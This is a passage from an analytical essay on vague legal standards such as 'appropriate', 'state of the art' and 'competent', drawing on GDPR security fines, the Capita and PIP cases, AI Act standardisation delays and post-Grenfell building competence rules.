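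In five cases the authority had found no violation. An algorithm grouped the other 45 by how many tags they shared. Four groups gave a good fit, and adding more improved it only slightly.

| Group | Cases | Fines, in euros | What authorities typically suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor organisation, usually no incident | 7 | 4,750 to 440,000 | Access according to need, access logs, staff training |
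| Non-technical mistakes | 12 | Warning to 4.5 million | Staff training, hidden recipients in mass emails, safe disposal |
| General breaches | 18 | Warning to 27.8 million | Encryption, multi-factor login, testing |
| Targeted attacks | 8 | Warning to 1.4 million | Industry standards, trained IT staff, regular audits |

The first group matters most for the meaning of "appropriate" because it shows that authorities sometimes enforce the duty before anything has gone wrong. In a typical case from 2020, a Swedish university hospital had based its staff's access to patient records only on whether they were doctors or nurses, so they could open almost any patient's file. The Swedish authority fined the hospital about €394,000, although no data had leaked. Cases in this group mostly involved public bodies with sensitive data about vulnerable people, so they are less informative about ordinary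 businesses.

Authorities also cleared an organisation that had suffered an incident, which fits the CJEU's later reading. But they did not always agree. The Belgian authority found no violation when an email containing personal data went to the wrong person, while other authorities had imposed fines in similar cases.

Organisational failings led to the highest median fine, at €73,000, compared with €56,000 for technical mistakes and €3,000 for human ones. This need not mean that authorities consider organisation more important, because the human mistakes often happened in small firms that held little sensitive data. Marjanov and colleagues warn that the study shows only correlations and that 50 cases are few. Because the sample consists almost entirely of violations, it also shows much more about what falls short than about what would have been enough.

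### Interserve: old systems and an untrained employee

Two British cases show in more detail how a regulator builds a case on the word "appropriate". The UK GDPR has the same Article 32, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces.

In October 2022 the ICO fined Interserve, a construction and outsourcing group, £4.4 million. An employee had forwarded a phishing email to a colleague, who opened it and installed malicious software. Interserve's antivirus program raised an alert, but the company did not investigate it thoroughly. The attacker kept access, compromised 283 systems and 16 accounts, removed the antivirus program and encrypted the data of up to 113,000 current and former employees.

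The ICO cited outdated software, poor risk assessment, the neglected alert and inadequate staff training. One of the two employees who handled the email had not done data protection training. This does not establish whether the training would have stopped the click, but an organisation can breach Article 32 without proof that a particular missing measure would have prevented the attack. Trials of phishing training test whether training prevents such clicks.

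### Capita: 58 hours against a one-hour target

Capita, an outsourcing group with about 34,500 employees, looked after pension records for more than 600 schemes. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), an employee's device downloaded a malicious file at 07:52 on 22 March 2023, probably from a web page and without the employee realising. By 08:00, Capita's security software had raised a high-priority alert. At 12:21, the attacker logged in with a domain administrator account, which controls the other accounts and machines in its part of the network. Capita isolated the device at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the alert. By then the attacker had moved elsewhere in the network. A week after the alert, the attacker began copying data on more than 6.6 million people, and then locked Capita's systems with ransomware.

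The regulator found two failings. First, Capita had done too little to stop an intruder from moving through the network and gaining more powerful accounts. It had neither "tiering", which confines each administrator account to one layer of the network, nor a system that grants administrator rights only when someone needs them.

The ICO took its benchmark for this from outside the law. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity body, recommended tiering in February 2018, three months before the GDPR applied. Microsoft gave similar advice. The ICO also used the Critical Security Controls, a widely used American checklist, and ISO 27001, an international security standard for which Capita was accredited.

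Capita's own testers had given more specific warnings. In the year before the attack, Capita ran 139 penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that look for weaknesses. Reports in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023 all described the weakness that the attacker probably used. Capita's written policy required business units to send such reports to a central security office, but Capita left each unit to deal with its own. It never showed that anyone had tested the systems from which the data leaked. Its criteria for choosing what to test did not take into account that eight of the nine affected units held especially sensitive data, such as health records.

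The second failing was the slow response. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour, but in every month from November 2022 up to the attack it did so for fewer than 30%. It often had one analyst on shift, when three would have been typical for its size.

Capita objected that the regulator should not enforce the target because it was an internal goal, not a legal or contractual duty, and the company had deliberately set it high to drive improvement. This is a reasonable worry, because if regulators hold companies to ambitious internal targets, companies will start setting modest ones.

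The ICO replied that it had to consider a company's internal measures, and it did not rely on the target alone. It also looked up the published response times of 16 other security monitoring services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. It acknowledged that no standard sets an exact time, but it did not need one because 58 hours was more than 14 times as long as the slowest of the 16.

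The regulator accepted that tiering a network of this size was complex and potentially expensive, but it did not attempt a cost calculation like that of Selzer and colleagues. It reasoned that a company with Capita's resources could be expected to do more than a small one, and pointed out that Capita had introduced the foundations of tiering during the recovery and later doubled its analysts. This argument relies on hindsight, since a company will find money after a disaster that it would not have found before. The regulator also counted these improvements among the mitigating factors it considered before settling on the fine, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). It had first proposed £45 million. Capita admitted the infringements and agreed not to appeal, so no court has tested the reasoning.

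Training mattered much less in the Capita case than in the Interserve case. The ICO named "insufficient training" only as one possible reason for the analysts' slow responses, alongside understaffing and inefficient processes. The findings were based on what Capita's people and systems did when an alert arrived, so a full set of training certificates would not have rebutted them.

### Has the word become a list?

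Lawyers read the Capita decision as guidance on what security the law requires. Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a £14 million fine for poor data security* calls it a "detailed roadmap" for large companies, and Mondaq's *ICO fines Capita £14 million for data breaches* treats the measures in it as a guide to "minimum security standards". This reading has some support. Alston & Bird lists three other recent British cases with similar failings, against Advanced Computer Software Group, DPP Law and 23andMe. European authorities had also suggested restricting access, testing systems and following up alerts years earlier. A large company that does none of these things can be fairly sure it is breaking the law.

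The list is much less useful for showing that a company complied. The ICO wrote that it was listing the standards Capita had failed to meet and made no comment on the rest. It also accepted that there were several appropriate ways to stop an intruder from moving through a network, and faulted Capita for having neither tiering nor an equivalent. Capita's ISO 27001 accreditation did not protect it. Under the CJEU's ruling, a court has to examine how the measures worked in practice, so meeting every item on a list does not create the presumption of compliance that a manufacturer gets from meeting a harmonised standard.

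The list also doesn't settle the middle cases. A company that isolates an infected laptop after three hours is well within the slowest published time, and the ICO thought that a response within four hours would probably have contained this attack. But the notice also cites an estimate that attackers now take just under two hours on average to move beyond the first machine. Whether three hours is appropriate depends on the company and its data, so the duty remains a standard even for one of the best-documented failings. Most of the list is irrelevant to a small business. Marjanov and colleagues write that nobody can expect a small beauty salon to comply fully with the ISO standards.

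Another objection is that a company learns what "appropriate" meant only after a breach. American companies have made the same complaint about the duty of "reasonable" security. Capita made a similar argument about fines, saying the rules for setting them were too uncertain to be lawful, partly because the ICO had published its fining guidance a year after the attack. The ICO rejected this because the law had listed the relevant factors since 2018. Capita accepted that its security had not been appropriate.

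The objection is weak in Capita's case. Capita could know what to do despite the vague word, because the NCSC's advice was public and the company's testers had told it about the weakness three times. By the regulator's account, Capita had been in breach since the GDPR took effect, almost five years before the attack. No authority made it act in that time. The fines issued without an incident show that authorities can step in earlier, but only seven of the 45 violations in the sample belong to the group where such fines were typical.

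The objection is stronger for a firm with no testers, no security staff and no lawyer to read a penalty notice of more than 130 pages. It needs to know in advance which measures to take and which it can reasonably leave out. Selzer and colleagues asked regulators in 2021 to define terms such as "implementation costs" and suggested that the European Data Protection Board explain in guidelines how to weigh each factor.

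## "State of the art": product safety law

Under the GDPR's security duty, the state of the art is one factor among several, but in product safety law it can set the level of protection that a product must reach before anyone may sell it. People use the phrase to mean what competent firms normally do, the best technique that anyone has made to work, or the latest findings in research journals. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has its own definition. German law uses a different phrase for each of the three meanings, and a case about a nuclear reactor explains how they differ.

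### Three levels

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) compares three phrases that German legislators use to make a law keep pace with technology.

| Phrase in the law | What a firm has to match | What an authority has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practitioners accept | The majority opinion among working technicians, which lags behind new technology |
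| State of the art | The most advanced technique that works, even if few firms use it | The technical facts themselves, since majority opinion no longer settles the matter |
| State of science and technology | Every precaution that current scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | The technical facts and the state of the scientific debate |

Suppose most insulin pumps sound an alarm when they are about to deliver too much. Two manufacturers sell pumps that also stop automatically, and trials show that this works. A university group has just found that the pumps' sensors drift in hot weather, and nobody knows how to prevent it. A pump with only an alarm meets the generally recognised rules. A law that refers to the state of the art would require the automatic stop, although most of the industry has not adopted it. A law that refers to the state of science and technology would also require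 the manufacturer to deal with the drift. The Constitutional Court held that if science shows a precaution is necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it, the authority must refuse the licence.

EU medical device law does not fit neatly on this scale because its phrase, "the generally acknowledged state of the art", combines the adjective from the lowest level with the noun from the middle one. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the alarm is enough, and a regulator could argue that it is not. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, supports the manufacturer. It equates the state of the art with generally accepted good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. Legislators had left the choice between the two levels open, and the standards committee made it.

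### Why the Kalkar court accepted a vague duty

Germany's Atomic Energy Act used the strictest of the three phrases. Authorities could license a nuclear plant only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In December 1972 they issued the first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The administrative court that heard the appeal thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

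The Constitutional Court upheld the law. It held that parliament has to take the fundamental decisions itself, and had done so by allowing nuclear energy in a formal statute. Parliament could leave the technical content to undefined terms, although this passes the work of defining them to the authorities and, if someone sues, to the courts, which then have to make up the "regulatory deficit". The Court accepted this because legislators who had to be precise would end up with impractical rules or with none. Even if a rigid safety rule could be written, it would be "regression at the expense of safety", because it would stay the same while knowledge advanced. Under the vague phrase, the required level of protection rises with what scientists know.

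The duty was vague, but the Court read it as requiring the best possible protection. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, especially where the consequences would be worse. The Court accepted a residual risk because nobody can rule out every accident with certainty.

The Court's argument works against a fixed rule that sets the most a firm has to do, but it is much weaker against a fixed minimum with an open duty on top, which would not hold anyone back. The Court left this choice to parliament, so the decision permits vague duties without recommending them everywhere. The circumstances also suited a vague duty unusually well, because there were few reactors, which on Kaplow's account keeps the expense of a standard low, and a specialised authority examined each one before it could operate.

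It also matters who decides what a vague standard requires. Germany's Federal Administrative Court built on Kalkar in its 1985 ruling on the Wyhl nuclear plant. It held that judges should not replace the licensing authority's assessment of scientific disputes with their own, according to a passage quoted in *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a court filing published by the campaigning doctors' group IPPNW. The CJEU has since taken nearly the opposite approach to data security, requiring national judges to examine an organisation's measures themselves.

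### From a general requirement to a CE mark

No authority could examine every toaster and hearing aid the way Germany examined its reactors. Since the 1980s the EU has instead relied on a system called the New Approach, described in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen. Breast implants can serve as an example of how it works.

EU legislators write only the essential requirements, for example that an implant must not endanger the patient. The Commission then asks one of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to supply the technical detail in a harmonised standard. For the implant, the standard might require that the shell survive 10,000 squeezes in a test machine (an invented figure).

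Next, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a product that meets the standard also meets the matching requirement. An authority can rebut this presumption, but if it doubts the implant, it has to explain why 10,000 squeezes were not enough. A manufacturer may ignore the standard and prove safety in another way, but it would have to build the whole argument itself, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that most manufacturers follow the standard instead.

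The last step depends on risk. For many products, manufacturers check their own work and attach the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU law. For riskier ones, a notified body has to check first. The manufacturer chooses this body and pays it. Under the medical devices directive that applied until the 2017 regulation replaced it, the notified body for a breast implant had three tasks:

- audit the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its written procedures for design, production and final inspection
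- examine the design file
- return periodically to see whether the manufacturer was following the approved system

If the quality system followed harmonised standards, the notified body had to presume that it was good enough.

This arrangement addresses much of the concern in Kalkar, because a committee can revise a standard as technology changes without a new law. But the notified body mostly checks the manufacturer's procedures and may never inspect the implants themselves.

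### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer that sold breast implants around the world. Its design file named a medical silicone gel made by Nusil. From October 2002, according to the French criminal investigation, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel instead. Health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports of implants rupturing, and the company collapsed within weeks. More than 500,000 women in 65 countries are believed to have received the faulty implants, according to the German broadcaster DW. PIP had used the two gels at random, so a woman could find out which one she had only by having the implant removed.

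PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never had an implant examined and, at least on the facts before the German courts, never inspected the business records.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, later had them removed, and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what a notified body has to do. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it must act "with all due diligence", which includes a duty to be alert. If there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take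 all the steps needed to find out whether the certificate can stand.

The Court also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, but it left the question of whether patients can claim compensation from them to national law. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen call the distinction "somewhat artificial", since the notified body has a duty to protect people who may be unable to enforce that duty.

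The national courts then had to decide whether there had been evidence that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because her submissions did not establish that the company knew or should have known of the fraud before she received her implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how a notified body could ever learn of such a fraud from visits that the fraudster knows about in advance.

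In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, relied on what criminal investigators had found in PIP's purchasing records. In 2004, PIP bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. Staff deleted purchases of the industrial gel from the database but left the Nusil figures unchanged. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and some told investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was among the first steps of an audit.

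The French court upheld the finding that this was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. PIP's employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew that auditors were coming, so such a visit would have exposed it. Asking Nusil about deliveries would also have confirmed the problem.

TÜV Rheinland argued that comparing gel purchases with implants was complex. An auditor would have to pick out one gel among many raw materials, separate the implant models and allow for old stock, which the company said made sense only if something already looked wrong. That is a fair explanation for missing a shortfall of 10% or 20%, but not for missing a year with no purchases. The company also cited professional auditing standards, which call for periodic audits and samples, but the court did not accept that these limited the duty to be alert.

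The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to another court in Lyon because it found the appeal court's findings contradictory. The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could have spotted the gap only in November 2004. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that it was itself a victim of a sophisticated fraud, as the criminal courts found, and that its job was to verify procedures, not test products. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two French rulings in 2024 again held that a certifier could be liable for inspections it should have made.

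The German and French results may differ because of the evidence more than the law, since the French courts had the purchasing figures. The case is weak evidence against harmonised standards, because nobody in either country disputed which gel PIP should have used. The vague duty that failed was the inspector's. The CJEU clarified that duty with another general phrase, "all due diligence", and patients had to litigate for years to learn what it required. The 2017 regulation on medical devices sets a simpler rule, requiring notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

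### When the standards are missing

The AI Act uses the same system for high-risk AI, which includes AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make their AI sufficiently accurate and robust. These duties are general, and the legislators expected harmonised standards to fill in the details during a transition period of two or three years, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* describes.

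Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) observe in *MARLA*, a paper with one contributor from the AI Office, that there is no consensus on what level of bias, robustness or accuracy amounts to compliance in a given setting. An engineer asked to assess robustness looks for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer thinks about obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's answer. Without a standard, the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants has to decide for itself how much the error rates for men and women may differ.

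By autumn 2025 the AI standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. Normally a draft goes to an enquiry, in which national members and others comment, and then to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, as an "exceptional and temporary" measure, they would skip the vote if the enquiry went well.

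CEN and CENELEC published the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management systems, in July 2026, according to their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Publication alone does not create a presumption of conformity. The European Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. The tracker Digital Policy Alert gives October 2026 as the date of the decision that creates the presumption for EN 18286, more than two months after the high-risk duties were due to begin applying.

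That standard covers how a provider organises its work. The risk management standard was still a draft when it went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and the catalogue entry for the logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, lists publication for 30 May 2027.

The EU's legislators therefore postponed the duties. In the preamble to their 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council blamed slow preparation by member states as well as the late standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, sets out the new dates:

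| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The quality management standard began to give a presumption of conformity about three months after it was adopted. Under the new schedule, if the logging standard appears on time and takes equally long to give that presumption, providers of recruitment tools will have only about three months to apply it.

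Raposo, a law professor who considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, thinks that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Whether the delay was the right response depends on why the standards are late. If the committees were merely slow, the delay solves the problem. If they cannot set thresholds because nobody knows the right ones, the finished standards may list procedures and leave the thresholds to each provider, who will still have to judge how much bias is too much. Buscemi and colleagues' account suggests the second explanation, and they also warn against standardising too early.

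The postponement contrasts with the GDPR, whose security duty took effect without harmonised standards. One difference is that a data controller can choose its measures and defend them later if a regulator asks, whereas the provider of a high-risk AI system has to assess and declare conformity before the first sale. Without a standard, the provider has to declare that its system meets requirements whose content nobody has settled.

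Notified bodies were also in short supply. Under certain conditions, the amendment lets bodies already authorised under other product laws, such as those for medical devices, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. To continue, a body must apply for authorisation under the AI Act, through a procedure that the amendment shortens. According to the amendment's preamble, a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need a notified body, and a manufacturer may still rely on harmonised standards instead if the law for that product allows it. The content of the standards matters even more in those cases, because no outside body will check the product before sale.

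### Private committees and paid access

Kalkar allowed parliament to leave technical content to public authorities and courts, whereas harmonised standards come from private organisations, in which industry supplies many of the experts. Few people would object if engineers decided how many squeezes an implant must survive. But engineers have no special authority to decide how many qualified women a recruitment tool may wrongly reject for each qualified man, because that is a question about fairness.

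The European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, examined this process and asked the Commission how it reviews AI standards, how transparent their drafting is and who can take part. The Commission replied that standards bodies act on its request and that it reviews each harmonised standard before publishing the reference. Defenders of the system add that standards are voluntary. Courts have also begun to supervise private standard-setting. In *James Elliott* (2016), the CJEU held that it can interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen see the PIP judgment as another step in this direction.

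The voluntary nature of standards is the weakest of these replies, because most manufacturers follow them and inspectors have to presume that products meeting them comply. Commission review is a stronger reply, since a public body can refuse a standard that falls short of the law. But it comes at the end, when refusing a standard prolongs a delay that the Commission was under pressure to end. The faster procedure adds to the problem. CEN and CENELEC say that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, but where they skip the vote, they deal with comments only in the *next* version of the standard. A civil society group that finds a serious flaw may therefore see the flawed version take effect first.

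The other objection is that anyone can read the AI Act for free, but the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is sold as a download. Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for the drafting. The price is a minor cost for a company that has to build a whole quality system, but a bigger obstacle for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the recruitment tool's maker had to do.

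The CJEU has accepted part of this objection. In March 2024 it ruled for two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people need to be able to learn what the law requires. The ruling lets people request a standard from the Commission, but this is slower than reading it online.

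### The state of knowledge as a defence

The German levels describe what a firm has to do, while a similar phrase in liability law marks the point at which a manufacturer stops being responsible. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026 and covers software, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market or while it was still under the manufacturer's control. The period of control matters for software, because a company that keeps updating its product also has to keep up with research on it.

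"Objective" refers to what was known in the world, regardless of what the manufacturer or its competitors knew. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, which contained a similar defence, the CJEU held that manufacturers are judged against the most advanced knowledge that was accessible at the time. This is close to the strictest German level, so a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it followed common industry practice.

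French courts have read the defence narrowly. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the Cour de cassation ruled in 2023 that the maker of the diabetes drug Mediator could not use the defence because the company knew of the defect. In September 2025 a court in Nanterre rejected the defence in a case about the epilepsy drug Depakine. The studies available when the doctor prescribed the drug were inconclusive, but the court found that they contained a scientific signal of the risk, which was enough to make the risk discoverable.

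A company can therefore satisfy the regulator and still lose in court. Suppose a manufacturer sells an AI tool for detecting skin cancer and follows every harmonised standard. Two years earlier, a small study found that such tools miss more cancers on dark skin, though other researchers doubted the result. The authority has to presume that the tool meets the requirements the standards cover. But if a patient with dark skin sues over a missed cancer and shows that the tool was defective, the manufacturer cannot rely on the standards alone. It has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, and on the Nanterre court's reasoning, the small study would probably defeat that claim.

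## "Competent": duties about the expertise of people

A manufacturer can keep up with the state of the art only if someone who works for it knows what that is. Many laws therefore set requirements for the people who do a job as well as for the product. They require these people to be expert, qualified or competent, words that are as vague as "appropriate". Lawmakers who want a more definite standard can require courses, certificates or tests.

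### Four ways to require expertise

The vaguest option is a general term that leaves employers to decide who satisfies it, such as the "expert knowledge" that the GDPR requires of data protection officers. A law can instead require a credential. The law firm briefing *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report* (Bevan Brittan) mentions that only people on a register may call themselves architects in the UK. Some laws require a set number of hours of training. Professional lorry and bus drivers in the EU must take 35 hours every five years, though the EU rules do not require a test at the end. Other laws make people show that they can do the task. Airline pilots, for example, must fly a simulator through an engine failure while an examiner watches.

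| Requirement | What an inspector can check | What the inspector can miss |
|---|---|---|
| General word | Why the employer chose this person | Whether the person knows enough |
| Credential | Whether the person is on the register | Skills that have faded, or that nobody examined |
| Training hours | Attendance | Whether anyone learned anything |
| Performance test | The result, against a pass mark | Skills outside the test, and carelessness on ordinary days |

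A required number of hours is the easiest standard to check but the weakest evidence of ability. A general standard such as "expert knowledge" is the hardest for an inspector to enforce. To show that an officer lacks expert knowledge, the inspector has to question the officer on the law, know the right answers, and then convince a court that the gaps matter. It is much easier to ask only how the employer chose the officer.

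A performance test avoids this problem, but only where examiners can stage the task and know the right response, as with an engine failure. They can't easily stage a year of advising a hospital on how to share patient records, and two good advisers might disagree about what to recommend. Legislators may therefore use a general word like "competent" because they have no test to prescribe.

### "Expert knowledge": data protection officers

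The GDPR requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The DPO advises the organisation on data protection law, monitors its compliance and deals with the data protection authority. The DPO must have "expert knowledge of data protection law and practices", and under the preamble the necessary level depends on what the organisation does with data. The GDPR does not require a specific exam, degree or number of training hours.

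In 2023, 25 data protection authorities looked into how organisations were applying these provisions. The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports the results. The authorities sent questionnaires to 61,962 recipients and received 17,490 responses, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs. One authority processed 10,257 of the responses. To keep the largest surveys from dominating the results, the EDPB calculated a percentage for each authority and reported the median, so its figures describe the middle authority and not the average organisation.

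On that measure, about 75% of respondents said that the role of DPO required expert knowledge of data protection regulation, and 66% said the same of data protection practices. The law requires both of every DPO, so the figures should be 100%. Some of the other 25% may have employed an expert anyway, because the question was about the requirements for the role and respondents could also tick "ability to fulfil the tasks". A larger share, 91%, said that their DPO, or the DPO's staff, had experience or expert knowledge. The EDPB pointed out that this answer combines the two, and that experience alone does not satisfy the GDPR.

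In the same survey, about 25% of DPOs reported more than 32 hours of training a year, which was the most common answer, and another 9.5% reported between 25 and 32 hours. Roughly two thirds received 24 hours (three working days) or less, including about 4% who received none.

The EDPB warned against drawing firm conclusions from these statistics about whether DPOs know enough. Most of the answers came from organisations describing their own compliance, which they may have overstated, and respondents in different countries may have understood the questions differently. The questionnaire also did not ask about an organisation's size or the kind of data it handled, so a DPO with eight hours of training might work for a village council or a hospital group. Hours of training are also a poor measure of knowledge, since a lawyer with ten years in the field may need fewer than a beginner. The EDPB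 was still concerned, because it thought keeping up with the EU's newer digital laws alone might take more time than many DPOs get for training.

Breaches of the DPO provisions carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Ten of the participating authorities had enforced them before the survey. The Belgian authority had issued eight decisions, on matters such as conflicts of interest, weak support for the DPO and failure to report to top management. The French authority had ordered 22 municipalities to appoint a DPO, and the Italian authority had issued 11 decisions against public bodies. The Dutch authority mostly treated a DPO's poor position in the organisation as a reason to increase a fine for another breach, and lawyers expect regulators to use the AI literacy duty in the same way.

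As part of the 2023 action, ten authorities opened, planned or continued formal investigations. The Croatian authority started 417 enforcement actions, the Swedish authority investigated 48 organisations and the Greek authority investigated 31 public bodies. The cases were still open when the EDPB adopted its report in January 2024, and the report gave no outcomes.

The earlier decisions whose subject the EDPB describes were about whether the organisation had appointed a DPO, published the contact details, given the DPO enough support or involved the DPO in decisions. None was about a DPO who knew too little, but the list is incomplete, so such cases may exist. An authority can establish most of the facts in the decisions described from documents, whereas a case about expertise would require something like an oral exam. This pattern fits what one would expect from a general word, and so do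 the EDPB's recommendations, which include more use of certification. Since 2018, for example, the French authority has approved bodies that certify DPOs' skills, though the certificate is optional.

### "Necessary competence": overseeing high-risk AI

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The requirement covers, for example, a recruiter who decides what to do with an AI ranking of job applicants, or a bank employee who reviews an AI credit score.

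Authority, training and competence differ a good deal in how easily an inspector can check them. Authority is the easiest, because it comes with the job. A recruiter who needs a manager's signature to depart from the ranking lacks it. In practice, so does a recruiter who has to process 200 applicants an hour, and an inspector could see that pace in the system's logs. The employer can prove training with records. Competence is again a general word, and the Act's preamble explains it mainly as "an adequate level of AI literacy", without defining what level is adequate.

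Article 14, on the design of high-risk systems, gives more detail. A provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much), override the output and stop the system. A company could test these abilities, for example by mixing 20 faulty rankings into a recruiter's normal work and counting how many the recruiter catches. Article 26 doesn't require such a test, but the results would be far better evidence of competence than attendance lists.

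The 2026 amendment postponed this duty and the other high-risk rules, so for recruitment tools it starts in December 2027. From then, a breach of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, while the Act sets no fine for poor AI literacy.

### Skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours: building after Grenfell

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread up the building's combustible cladding and killed 72 people. Professional firms had added the cladding in a recent refurbishment, which the local authority's building inspectors oversaw.

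The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024. It found that the architects, Studio E, had no experience of cladding high-rise housing and did not recognise that the panels were dangerous. The fire risk assessor had misrepresented his experience and made up some of his qualifications, and the tower's managers had let him gradually take on the job without a formal selection process. According to the trade magazine Building, the inquiry thought that failures like those in the refurbishment were probably widespread in the industry.

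The fire risk assessor's case also shows that letters after a name are useful evidence of competence only if there is a register and the client checks it. The inquiry recommended mandatory accreditation for fire risk assessors and, according to the facilities management magazine FMJ, a licensing scheme for contractors who work on higher-risk buildings.

In 2018, Dame Judith Hackitt's government-commissioned review called for higher and more consistent standards of competence, and the Building Safety Act followed in 2022. Since 1 October 2023, a new part of *The Building Regulations 2010* (2010) has required every individual who does design or building work in England to have the "skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours necessary" to do it lawfully. Companies need "organisational capability", which the regulations define as "appropriate" policies, procedures, systems and resources. Trainees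 are exempt if someone competent supervises them.

This definition unusually includes "behaviours", which covers cooperating with others, refusing work that would break the rules, and turning down work beyond one's ability. CIBSE's *Dutyholder and competence regulations*, a guide from the building services engineers' institution, highlights the duty to refuse. An architect who knows that a panel burns but specifies it anyway because the client wants to save money has the skills and knowledge but is not competent under this law.

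An inspector would struggle to measure a willingness to refuse. The regulations partly make up for this by requiring checks before anyone starts work. Whoever hires a designer or builder must take "all reasonable steps" to make sure the person is competent. On higher-risk buildings, which are mainly residential blocks of at least 18 metres or seven storeys, they must also ask about serious sanctions in the previous five years, such as a stop notice or a conviction under safety law. They must give the client a written record of the checks, or keep it themselves if they are the client. Past sanctions are the most concrete evidence of behaviour in the scheme, but a careless builder who has never been caught will have none.

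The law sets more specific requirements for building inspectors than being "competent". They must register with the new Building Safety Regulator, which divides them into classes according to what they can do unsupervised. Inspectors reach the higher classes through a mix of credentials and testing. In one scheme, described by the trade site TheBigRedGuide, candidates submit a portfolio that includes a technical report and then attend an interview with their peers.

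The Building Safety Regulator told a House of Lords committee in 2025 that about 3,000 inspectors had been assessed, and that 70% of them had proved their competence "at the level they were expecting". The other 30%, some of whom had presumably worked in this regulated profession for years, did not prove the level they expected, though some may still have qualified for a lower class. Attendance records would not have revealed this gap. Inspectors who missed the assessment deadline dropped to the lowest class and had to work under supervision, according to Inside Housing's *BSR confirms some inspectors will need to work under supervision*.

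### What the building regulator's figures measure

Developers of higher-risk buildings now face a similar test, although it examines their work rather than their people. Before construction can start, they must show at a stage called gateway 2 that the design complies with the regulations and that they have robust arrangements for appointing competent people. Under the old system, they could build while they waited for approval.

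According to the regulator's 2025 evidence, 40% of gateway 2 applications failed the first check, often because basic documents were missing. The regulator also assesses how owners manage fire and structural risks in occupied towers, and by 29 August 2025 it had refused 268 of 346 certificates. A few owners had not considered structural failure. This 77% refusal rate does not represent all owners, because the regulator began with the tallest and riskiest buildings. But so many refusals are hard to explain by vague rules alone, since the technical standards for the buildings had hardly changed.

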